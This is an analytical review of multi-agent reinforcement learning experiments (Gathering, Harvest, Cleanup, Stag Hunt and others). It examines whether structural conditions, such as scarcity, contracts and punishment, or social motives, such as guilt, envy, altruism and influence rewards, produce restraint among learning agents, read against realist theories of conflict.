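The best evidence for a structural explanation of conflict comes from experiments in which every agent pursues only its own reward and researchers change the agents' surroundings. Researchers first varied how scarce food was and how long an attack disabled its victim, and later added contracts, punishments and votes. Some studies of rules and reputation also gave the agents a social motive, so they need separate treatment even though they look purely structural.

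### Scarce apples and long absences

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Gathering for 40 million steps under many combinations of two settings: how long an apple takes to grow back, and how long a player stays out of the game after its rival tags it with the beam. The agents earned no reward for tagging. Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring.

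Agents became highly aggressive when they trained where apples were scarce or where a tagged player stayed away for a long time, and they fired less when apples were plentiful or a tagged player soon came back. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, the rate almost always rose. Leibo and colleagues plot the rates but give no summary number, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

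An example with invented numbers helps explain the pattern. Suppose a player can eat at most one apple every five steps. If the field supplies an apple every two steps, both players already eat as fast as they can, so removing one doesn't help the other. If the field supplies only one apple every ten steps, two players who share equally each get one every twenty steps, while a player alone gets one every ten. Removing the rival for 100 steps then gains the shooter five extra apples. Removing it for 5 steps gains a quarter of an apple, which is less than the shooter loses if it spends ten steps taking aim.

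As Jervis would expect, a long absence for the agent that is hit favours the attacker, because one successful strike secures the apples for some time. The agents fought without needing a drive to dominate.

Gathering is an imperfect example of the security dilemma because it gives players a reason to attack out of greed as well as fear. When Leibo and colleagues estimated its payoffs, most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which combine the two motives. Greed comes in because a player can remove a peaceful rival and eat everything. Players also have reason to fear being peaceful, since a player who never fires never has the field to itself, while two aggressive players keep removing each other and each gets some time alone. To show that actors seeking only safety will clash, a realist needs a game without the greed.

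The peaceful agents may not have been showing restraint, strictly speaking, because restraint requires a temptation. If apples are so plentiful that removing a rival gains nothing, an agent that does not fire gives nothing up.

### Patience, memory and brainpower

In Wolfpack, the second game that Leibo and colleagues designed, cooperation is harder to learn than defection, which here means hunting alone. Two agents, the wolves, chase prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The premise is that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one.

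Raising the bonus for hunting together, or the distance within which both wolves count as present, led to more wolves per capture. Some agents learned to cooperate by meeting first and then hunting as a pair, and others by finding the prey and waiting for their partner. In the settings that Leibo and colleagues tried, the payoffs in Wolfpack could form a Chicken game, a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters could therefore change the wolves' incentives while keeping them selfish.

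They then changed the agents themselves, again leaving the rewards of the game alone.

| Change to the agent | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Longer foresight (discount factor closer to 1) | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

Foresight probably encourages attacks in Gathering because firing takes time now and brings apples later, which is of little value to an agent that heavily discounts the future. When apples were very abundant, though, even the most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. The usual argument that patience encourages cooperation in repeated games, because patient players have more to lose from retaliation, applies only if a player can connect its partner's retaliation with its own earlier betrayal. These agents instead treated each other as part of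 a slowly changing environment.

The default store of experience held 100,000 steps, and the larger one held a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the rival helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim, and that it gives wolves more chances to learn to hunt together. They also suggest that small networks were less able to fight in Gathering because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples, and that they tended to hunt alone in Wolfpack because coordination takes more capacity.

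None of these changes alters an agent's motive, if a motive is what training rewards the agent for. An apple was worth 1 and a hit was worth 0 in every version of Gathering. Network size limits what an agent can learn to do, and the store of experience affects how well it can respond to its partner. Foresight is the hardest case, because people treat impatience as a character trait, but the discount factor affects only how much a delayed reward counts. Patient and impatient agents both seek their own apples and are equally indifferent to everyone else's. An agent with a small network may be peaceful only because it aims badly, so its peacefulness would be a poor reason to trust it with a larger network.

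### A commons that its users fight over

In Gathering, apples grow back whatever the players do. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studies a resource that its users can destroy. Twelve selfish agents share an orchard that works much like the one in Harvest. The beam in this version removes its target for 25 steps instead of issuing a fine, and neither player directly gains or loses any reward.

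A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could handle the delay between overeating and scarcity. But when twelve agents learned together, restraint did not last. For roughly the first 900 episodes they moved about, ate what they found and learned not to use the beam, while apples remained plentiful. They then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

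After about 1,500 episodes the orchard began to recover because the agents started to fight. They learned that removing a competitor with the beam benefited them when apples were scarce, and they gradually learned to attack even when apples were more plentiful. With several players out of the game at any moment, the rest could eat freely without exhausting the stock. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level, while peace, measured as the share of time players spent untagged, steadily declined. In a comparison run without the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower.

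A commons can therefore be sustained without any peace among its users. The agents attacked one another constantly, as realists would expect, yet the orchard survived without a government. This hardly counts as restraint, since the orchard survived because the conflict left fewer agents there to eat.

A clearer case of restraint appeared when Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to occupy a small territory, drive the others out and harvest its apples at a sustainable rate. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map and earned less. If one of them left apples on the trees, a competitor might eat them. The armed agent could expect to collect what it left, so it had a selfish reason to harvest less now and get more later. Economists make the same argument for private property, though this agent held its territory by force.

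On the four walled or partly walled maps that Perolat and colleagues built next, this solution could leave some agents worse off. All twelve agents could now use the beam. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples for a long time, and inequality rose. Where there were extra entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage. The other agents eventually caught up on one single-entrance map, but they never did on a map where one region was also more fertile than the rest.

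Late in training, an agent with a tagging policy earned more than one without, however many of the others tagged. The only equilibrium was therefore for all twelve agents to tag. The average reward would have been highest with five taggers and seven peaceful agents, but each of the seven would have earned more by tagging too. The selfish learners had found an arrangement that kept the orchard alive, but they could not move from it to a better one.

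### Contracts that nobody can break

Human communities often manage a fishery or a pasture by agreement, and *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gave selfish agents a way to do the same. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between players depending on what they do. Any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, the game makes the transfers automatically. In Cleanup, for example, an agent can offer others some of its reward for each piece of waste they remove, because the extra apples will be worth more to it than the reward it gives up.

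For example, suppose a contract in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 requires a defector to pay θ to a cooperator. A lone defector then gets 4 − θ, and its partner gets θ. Cooperating with a cooperator is better when 3 > 4 − θ, and cooperating with a defector is better when θ > 1. Any payment above 1 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. Selfish players have good reason to sign, since they would get 1 each without the contract and 3 each with it.

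Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result for games in which players can observe the full state. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the largest possible total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out.) The proof depends on the proposer's selfishness. The other players will accept a contract that leaves them no worse off than having none, so the proposer can keep the whole gain and does best by maximizing the total.

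This is efficient but hardly fair. In the example, the partner would get 1 without a contract, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of up to 2 and finish with 5 while the partner gets 1. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that the guarantee can fail if more than one agent may make proposals.

They tested the idea with groups of two, four and eight agents, running each experiment five times. One comparison group trained separately with no contracts. Agents in another could give away reward at any step (gifting) but could not commit to future gifts. In most of the games, gifts could be as large as the contractual payments. As a benchmark, they trained a single controller to run all the agents and maximize their total reward.

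In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of every size reached the best possible total with contracts, but only a poor one with separate training or gifting. Cleanup and Harvest were harder, because a proposer cannot judge a contract until the others have learned how to act under it. In the larger groups, standard training with contracts often failed. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before training them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, the agents in Cleanup and Harvest generally did at least as well as the single controller. The exception was two-player Harvest, where the agents had so much room that they hardly interfered with each other and did best when trained separately. The paper shows the results in bar charts and does not give exact totals in the text.

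The most useful part of this experiment is the comparison between agents with contracts and agents with gifting. Both groups were selfish and could transfer reward, but only the agents with contracts could bind themselves in advance. This ability made the difference, as Hobbes and Waltz would expect. A structural realist can accept the result without conceding anything, because the enforcement is perfect. A contract changes the reward itself, so an agent that signs one cannot break it, and states have never had comparable enforcement.

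Christoffersen and colleagues also decided in advance which behaviour the contracts would penalise. In Harvest, the only available contracts penalised a player for taking an apple with fewer than four others around it, and the agents chose the size of the penalty. People negotiating over a real fishery would first have to work out which behaviour to penalise.

### Reputation needs somebody who cares about it

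Players who cannot sign contracts may still behave better if others can see what they do. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), McKee, Hughes and colleagues compared two five-player versions of Cleanup. In one version, players could tell each other apart and follow how much each had cleaned, while in the other they were largely indistinguishable. McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each version and recruited 120 people, who played both.

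Groups of agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. The F statistics, which compare the gap between conditions with the remaining variation, were 1,090.7 for cleaning and 2,030.3 for reward. People showed the same pattern, with values of 199.4 and 89.4. These effects are strong relative to the noise, although an F statistic does not measure how many extra apples a group ate. Both people and agents relied more on taking turns at the river when they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more consistently tended to earn more.

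The agents were not purely selfish, though. Besides the reward for apples, each received an intrinsic reward of

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. With α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, an agent lost about fifteen times as much for falling behind the average as for exceeding it by the same amount. The formula has the same shape as Fehr and Schmidt's, but it compares contributions instead of earnings. In effect, the designers gave the agents a concern for their reputation.

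Since the motive was the same in both versions, the experiment isolates an effect of information. It shows that a motive to keep up with others has a stronger effect when an agent can see what the others have done. It does not show whether selfish agents would clean merely because others were watching. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that they might not. In that study, a reputation mechanism alone was not enough to make reinforcement learners cooperate, but adding intrinsic rewards made cooperation possible.

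In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) again found that human groups succeed in Cleanup when players are identifiable and fail when they are anonymous, and that a model of reputation-based cooperation reproduces the difference. Largely the same team ran both studies, so the second is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

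### Paying agents to punish

A selfish agent has little reason to punish those who harm the group, because the punisher bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) removed this obstacle by rewarding punishment. Eight players at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. The berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, a player began to get only 1 point per berry, and it had no way to identify the poison beforehand except by colour.

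Players could hit each other with a beam; the user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Köster and colleagues added a rule under which a player that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others. Anyone who hit a marked player received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The environment marked rule-breakers, but selfish players chose whether to punish them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a lawspeaker declared the law and private individuals enforced it.

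Without the rule, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. With the rule, they learned first to punish marked players and then to avoid the berry. The rule solved this credit assignment problem by adding a penalty that came soon after eating.

A third set of groups also had a "silly rule" that marked players for eating a harmless berry. These groups ate the poison less often, although they had more rules to learn. In the middle of training, they also earned more total reward than groups with only the useful rule, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. This advantage was significant in two consecutive tenths of training (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005, and t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) but did not last to the end. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement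 behavior in artificial agents*, later attributed the benefit to the extra practice a silly rule gives agents in learning to enforce rules in general.

This is good evidence that selfish agents can learn to enforce and obey a rule, but weaker evidence about conflict. Berries grew back so quickly that the players hardly competed for them, and eating the poison mainly hurt the eater. Punishers gained only because of the bounty, which transferred 35 points to them from the offender. Each justified punishment still lowered the group's total score by 20 points.

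In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead gave agents a motivation to punish whatever the group disapproved of, and let them all observe every punishment. The agents developed social norms without the environment supplying a rule. But like agents with a concern for reputation, they had a social motive as well as more information, so the result cannot be credited to the surroundings alone.

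### A sovereign chosen by vote

Hobbes thought that people escape a state of war by submitting to a ruler. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, modelled this idea with four agents on a grid of sixteen squares. Each agent could farm its own territory or invade a neighbour's. Farming earned a point per square held, while an invasion gained the invader 10 points and lost the victim 25. At regular intervals the agents could vote to defer to a sovereign. If more than half voted to defer, all four had to stay where they were and farm until the next vote, and the sovereign gave everyone a bonus. If the vote failed, those who had voted to defer lost 10 points.

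Long compared "Hobbesian" learners with ordinary ones over 250,000 steps in three trials. Among the Hobbesian learners, invasions fell to zero and total reward rose quickly to a high, stable level. The ordinary learners improved slowly and erratically and kept invading each other.

The sovereign doesn't explain the difference between the Hobbesian and ordinary learners, because both could cast the same votes and collect the same bonuses. They differed in how they learned. Only the Hobbesian learners used the bonus to update their estimates of what deferring was worth. They also updated their estimates after every player's move, as if each had made the move itself, and so learned from four times as many turns. Long likens this to empathy, but it isn't a social motive, because each agent still valued only its own reward. It also isn't a change of institutions.

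The comparison is therefore better evidence about learning to use a sovereign than about the effect of having one. Part of the fall in invasions was also automatic, because the rules made invasion impossible after a successful vote, but the agents still had to learn to keep voting for the sovereign. Long's experiment had only three trials and introduced several changes together, so it cannot show which of them was necessary.

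### The motive that never varied

The agent that guarded its part of the orchard and the agents that paid each other to clean a river kept a resource productive without being rewarded for the welfare of others. Suitable surroundings can therefore be enough to produce restraint without a prosocial motive. Every agent in each of these comparisons had the same motive, so the experiments could not test whether a different motive would have changed the outcome.

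In Gathering, abundance kept selfish agents peaceful because removing a rival earned them nothing. An agent that lost reward for every apple its rival ate would still have had a reason to fire, and a stronger one in a richer field, where the rival could eat more. Two agents that shared all their apples equally would have had little reason to fire even when food was scarce, since time spent aiming would have reduced their shared harvest.

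## Experiments that keep the surroundings and change what agents are rewarded for

Hughes and colleagues changed what agents were rewarded for in Cleanup and Harvest but kept the rules, maps, apple growth, beams and number of players the same. They compared groups of five selfish agents with groups in which some or all members were inequity-averse, meaning they also lost reward when earnings were unequal. The inequity-averse agents could also see how much every player had recently earned, so they differed from the selfish agents in information as well as motive.

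### Guilt and envy over many steps

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for envy and guilt compares the players' final payoffs from a single decision. It would give strange results if a designer applied it separately to each step of a long game. Most agents collect nothing at any given step, so an agent that picked an apple would be ahead for that step and level with the others at the next, even if it had eaten far more than they had overall. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a running score that rises with every reward and then fades:

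eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here r is the extrinsic reward, γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that the designer chooses to control how fast the score fades. Agent i then learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

As before, α measures envy and β measures guilt. Hughes and colleagues tried many values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

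A guilt of 0.05 is much smaller than the 1/4 that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma required, but it penalises the agent at every step for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose the running score keeps 95 per cent of its value from one step to the next (an invented figure), and an agent picks an apple while its four neighbours have nothing. It loses 0.05 at once, 0.0475 at the next step, and so on. Ignoring discounting, these losses add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, exactly the reward for the apple. If every neighbour had picked an apple at the same time, the agent would have lost nothing.

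Hughes and colleagues tested the effects of these motives in three simple games. Two players sat in separate rooms, and one of them had a button that affected the other. In the first game, one player started with all the apples and could send any it had not yet eaten to the other room. In the second, a player with twice as many apples as the other could create more for the other player without giving up any of its own. In the third, the poorer player could destroy the richer player's remaining apples.

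Selfish agents had no reason to press any of these buttons, and they didn't. Guilty agents gave apples away, even when this reduced their own supply. Envious agents destroyed the richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. Surprisingly, envy still did more than guilt to save the orchard in Harvest.

### Guilt at the river

Selfish agents failed to sustain cooperation in Cleanup. When all five agents had the guilt motive, two of them learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group earned much more. This result did not depend on fines. An agent with the guilt motive loses reward when it eats more than its neighbours, and the quickest way to stop the loss is to clean the river, which produces apples for the others.

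Guilt is the clearest case in these experiments of a motive causing restraint. Nobody enforced an agreement, and the agents could still fine each other or leave the cleaning to somebody else. But the group relied on two regular cleaners, so the five agents did not share the work equally.

Envy brought no such improvement in Cleanup, where agents have to discover a new action, cleaning the river. An envious agent can fine a player 50 points for eating too much, which discourages eating but does not teach that player to walk to the river and clean it.

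Hughes and colleagues also calculated when guilt should work in a large group. Suppose that, in the short run, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d. If x of the N players cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)·x/N. With guilt of weight b, its payoff becomes

d − b·(d − c)·x/N

This is lower than c only when b·x/N is greater than 1. With b = 2, guilt makes cooperation the better choice only if more than half the group already cooperates. A weight below 1, the range Fehr and Schmidt considered realistic, would never be enough in this calculation. The running scores may help agents get past this limit, because an agent is penalized for the same lead many times.

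As in the one-shot game, guilt sustains cooperation more easily than it starts it. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in Cleanup learn early to clean enough for guilt to take effect, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to overeat. Guilt also has to be widespread in the group, because selfish agents can easily exploit a few guilty ones.

### Envy in the orchard

In Harvest, giving all five agents guilt produced only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt is a noisy signal because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. An agent may be ahead only because it happens to be standing in a rich patch. The formula also penalises unequal rather than excessive consumption, so five agents that strip the orchard at the same speed incur no guilt penalty.

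Envy had a much larger effect. Even one envious agent among four selfish ones made the orchard last longer by fining the players that harvested too quickly.

A rough calculation shows why one agent would take on this work. Suppose one neighbour's running score is L points higher than the envious agent's, and the other three neighbours are level with the agent. With envy of 5, the agent loses 5/4 × L in reward at that step because of the leader. Hitting the leader removes this loss. But the agent loses 1 point by firing, which also puts it 1 point behind each of the other three neighbours, so it loses another 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 through envy. Both gaps fade at the same rate, so firing increases the agent's total reward over time once the leader is a little more than 3 points ahead.

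The fine is a powerful deterrent because an apple adds 1 to an agent's reward and a fine subtracts 50. A selfish agent therefore gains nothing on average from an extra apple if taking it raises the chance of a fine by two percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why overeaters in particular get fined: staying out of the policing agent's way may itself spread the harvest more thinly, and policing agents avoid fining others that might fine them back.

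The orchard survived and the agents ate many more apples than selfish groups did, but fines destroyed so much reward that Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient. They compare it with laboratory experiments in which people also waste a great deal on punishment. Envy worked only if the penalty reached the agent when the overeating happened.

### When one agent's motive is another's surroundings

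The experimenters changed only one agent's motive. Envy led that agent to fire at its neighbours, which deterred the other four agents in the orchard from eating as much. Those four remained selfish, so for them the change was in their surroundings.

This agent is a poor model of prosocial restraint. It protected the orchard by attacking the others, and it would have attacked whoever was ahead whether or not the orchard benefited. In the game with the button that destroys apples, an agent with the same motive only wasted food. A structural realist could easily accept the result in Harvest, since order there depended on an actor able and willing to punish. The realist would only have to concede that this actor's motive came from its designer and not from the struggle to survive.

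The result also depends on the fining beam. Without it, an envious agent could catch up with a richer neighbour only by eating faster, which would harm the orchard. But the beam alone was not enough, because the selfish agents also had it and failed to preserve the apples.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports a milder version of the same effect. One selfish agent played Cleanup with agents that earned an intrinsic reward for imitating how much the selfish agent did for the group. The selfish agent learned to clean, because its partners would clean if it did, and the group earned far more than a group of only selfish agents. Imitators that had to learn during play which actions helped the group performed almost as well as those given a ready-made measure of helpfulness.

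Again, the social motive of some agents led an agent without one to show restraint, this time because its neighbours returned favours. In any group with mixed motives, whether a cause of restraint counts as a motive or as part of the surroundings depends on whose behaviour one is explaining.

### Caring about a partner in the Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt offers a more direct test of whether concern for others can overcome fear. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the reward

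(1 − a) × its own reward + a × its partner's reward

An agent with a = 0 is selfish, and one with a = 1/2 weighs both players' rewards equally. This weighting is a two-player reward exchange used as a motive.

In their basic game, each player receives 2 if both hunt the stag, and a player that forages receives 1 whatever the other does. A player that hunts alone receives g, which the researchers varied. If g = −4 and the partner hunts with probability p, a selfish player should hunt when 2p − 4(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p must exceed 5/6. A player that weighs both rewards equally values the outcome where only one player hunts at (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, whichever player it is. It should hunt when 2p − 1.5(1 − p) is greater than −1.5p + (1 − p), which means p must exceed 5/12. In this game, equal concern for the partner halves the required probability for any value of g.

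Learning makes these thresholds matter more, because players who start out confident hunt, see each other hunting and grow more confident, while players who start out doubtful forage and confirm each other's doubts. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If even one player is prosocial enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable result of learning, unless the players start from certainty.

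One prosocial player can be enough because it hunts when a selfish player in its place would still avoid the risk. Its partner then learns that hunting is safe and starts hunting for its own reward. In simulations with reinforcement learners, making one of the two agents prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success.

Changing the motive of a single agent often removed the effect of fear, even though the agents had no enforcer and no means of communication. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the realist argument. However, an agent that forages does not attack or take anything from its partner, so the game represents the fear of relying on someone. Representing the fear of invasion would need a game in which the cautious choice harms the other player.

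The surroundings also limited what concern for others could achieve. Hunting became rarer as the penalty for hunting alone grew. In groups of five, making one agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances when the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone.

The hardest case was a game in which five players choose how much effort to put into a joint project and the lowest effort determines its success. They coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and success was very valuable, because a player that cares about the group still wastes effort whenever somebody else does less. If each of the other four players is 80 per cent likely to make a full effort, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent.

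Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games with many steps. In one, a stag chases the nearer of two agents around a grid of 25 squares. The agents gain 5 points each if they step on it together, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. They can also collect plants worth 1 point each. In another game, which they also call Harvest but which is much simpler than the orchard, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or leave it to mature. Picking a mature plant gives both agents 2 points. The other games reward a pair for keeping up a joint sequence of moves, with a growing penalty for the agent whose partner breaks it off.

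Prosocial agents generally did better in all of these games, but a single prosocial agent helped much more with the plants than with the stag. If one agent waits for plants to mature, its partner easily discovers that waiting brings more reward. In the stag game, the stag chases one of the agents, which tends to run into it alone early in training and learns to stay away, whether or not it is prosocial. When both agents are prosocial, the more distant one also has a reason to come and help. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they almost never caught it together by accident.

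### Altruism and fairness together

Concern for a partner's reward and dislike of inequality can also work in combination. Wei, Ogura and colleagues tested this in two-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, 2022). The paper appeared online in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference notice and compares methods from that period or earlier. The notice comes with the conference's template, so it does not prove that the conference accepted the paper.

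For positive rewards, each agent's motive has the form

u = (a·own^ρ + (1 − a)·other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls how much it minds inequality. When ρ = 1, the formula is a simple weighted sum, and lower values favour equal rewards. Suppose a = 1/2 and the agents have 10 apples between them. With ρ = 1, any division is worth 5. With ρ = 1/2, an equal division is still worth 5, but giving everything to one agent is worth only 2.5.

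Wei and colleagues applied this formula to agents' future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues had compared past rewards. Their agents were also very generous, since with a = 0.3 each put more than twice as much weight on its partner's reward as on its own.

In Cleanup, the researchers made the task harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. They trained each kind of pair ten times. The table gives the number of runs in which both agents, one or neither cleaned regularly, and the pair's combined reward per step. The Harvest figures come from a single random seed.

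| Motive | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans | Reward in Cleanup | Reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Joint reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Agents with the combined motive did best in both games. In Harvest, they collected apples at a steady rate throughout the episode, while the selfish and inequity-averse pairs had almost emptied the map by the end. When Wei and colleagues varied the two parts of the motive separately, more altruism prevented the decline in Harvest, but a stronger preference for equality made little difference until they set it to an extreme value. This agrees with the weak effect of guilt in the larger orchard. Two agents can collect equal numbers of apples and still take too many, but an agent that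 values its partner's future apples has a direct reason to leave some on the trees.

Altruism in this experiment came closer to prosocial restraint than envy did, because the agents tended not to punish each other. But the evidence is thin, because two agents are much easier to coordinate than five, and the Harvest result comes from a single run, so its reliability is unknown. Even in the harder version of Cleanup, one of the two selfish agents always cleaned, presumably because a few apples are better than none.

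The poor performance of inequity aversion in Wei and colleagues' experiments suggests that the success Hughes and colleagues reported may not carry over easily to new conditions. It does not refute the earlier result, because Wei and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and only two players. In Cleanup, all the agents quickly learned not to fine each other, so they had no effective way to act on envy.

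Altruism can leave rewards unequally shared. In every run with the pairs that maximised their joint reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate. An agent that cares only about the total has no incentive to increase its own share. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with five agents. They gave each agent its own reward plus a multiple of the sum of everyone else's, and got the best results with a multiple of 0.85. The groups' total reward rose in both Cleanup and Harvest, but in Cleanup every group with a total above 20 included at least one agent that earned nothing or less.

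### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques and colleagues included those prosocial agents only as a comparison. They were mainly interested in rewarding an agent for influencing what other agents did, regardless of anyone's welfare. Altruistic and inequity-averse agents need access to the others' rewards, whereas an agent rewarded for influence needs only information about how the others would respond to its actions.

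At each step, after an agent acts, the algorithm calculates how likely another agent is to take each of its possible actions given what the first agent did. It repeats the calculation for each counterfactual action, meaning one the first agent could have taken instead. It then averages all the results, weighting each by how likely the first agent was to take the corresponding action. This average is the other agent's expected behaviour when the first agent's action is unknown. The influence reward is the difference between the other agent's actual probabilities and this average.

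For agent k, the formula is

cₖ = Σⱼ≠ₖ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

where a stands for an action and s for what agent j observes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability P in the first set by ln(P/Q), where Q is the corresponding probability in the second set, and adds up the results. The agent's full reward is a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and cₖ.

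Suppose agent A can move left or right and does each half the time. If A moves left, agent B goes to the river with probability 0.9 and stays in the field with probability 0.1. If A moves right, these probabilities are reversed. On average, B goes to the river half the time. Whichever way A moves, its influence reward is therefore

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

in units called nats. If B ignored A completely, the reward would be zero.

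The reward measures how much B's behaviour changes, regardless of whether B is better off. Suppose A's first action is to show B where the apples are, and its second is to fire at B and drive it away from them. If B's probabilities are the same as before, A receives 0.37 either way. The reward is therefore quite different from altruism, although papers on the subject often group the two together as social motives.

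The formula also gives no reward for steady help. If A always moved left, B's average behaviour would be the same as its behaviour when A moves left, so A would earn nothing, however useful moving left was. To earn the reward, an agent has to vary its actions in ways that others can use. Jaques and colleagues show that, on average, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other.

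A small test game shows how the motive can lead to generosity. One agent is locked in a box, and the other can either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box after training, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. They received a burst of influence reward for doing so because it changed what the trapped agent did. But they gave up almost nothing by opening the box, since the apples could not run out. If locking another agent in had changed its behaviour as much, that would have earned influence reward too.

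### Signals, messages and predictions

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest with three designs, each with five agents. In the first, some agents earned the extra reward for influencing others through ordinary actions. The other agents could see what these influencers had just done, even when the influencers were out of view. For comparison, the researchers trained selfish agents that could also see each other's actions. These did somewhat better than ordinary selfish agents, but agents with the influence reward eventually did much better than both.

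One influencer in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple. Its movement told agents that could not see the apple that one had grown, and an agent at the river could tell from its standing still that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance that bees use to tell each other about food.

The example explains why influence can help a group, but it is more about coordination than restraint. The influencer gave its neighbours useful information, and the experiment does not show that it gave up any apples to do so. Jaques and colleagues mostly inferred cooperation from higher total rewards. They acknowledge that an agent might also influence others non-cooperatively, and that the result may depend on the environment and the weight of the influence reward.

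Their second design was meant to avoid this danger. Each agent could send a symbol at every step, and the influence reward trained only the part of the agent that chose the symbols. The part that chose physical actions learned only from apples and fines. A listener could ignore any message, so Jaques and colleagues argue that it would change its behaviour only if the message helped it earn more reward, and that a speaker would therefore have to be informative to influence it.

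The results fit this argument. Agents sent more consistent messages, and their groups earned more reward for most of the training. Listeners reacted selectively, with influence rising above its average in fewer than a tenth of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations do not prove that listening caused the gain, because settings that made agents learn well could have increased both influence and reward.

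The argument rules out less than it seems to. Jaques and colleagues note that agents don't benefit from lying in their games because they meet repeatedly and would stop listening to a liar, but that this may not be true of a single encounter. Even honest messages can be hostile. If a speaker with a weapon warns that it is about to fire, the listener benefits from leaving the apples to avoid a fine. Listeners would therefore learn to respond to credible threats, and the speaker would earn its influence reward by coercing them.

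In the third design, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to calculate its influence. This removed the need for a central program with access to every agent's policy. An agent received the reward only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about the rest were less reliable.

The table gives the total reward at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
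|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence calculated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

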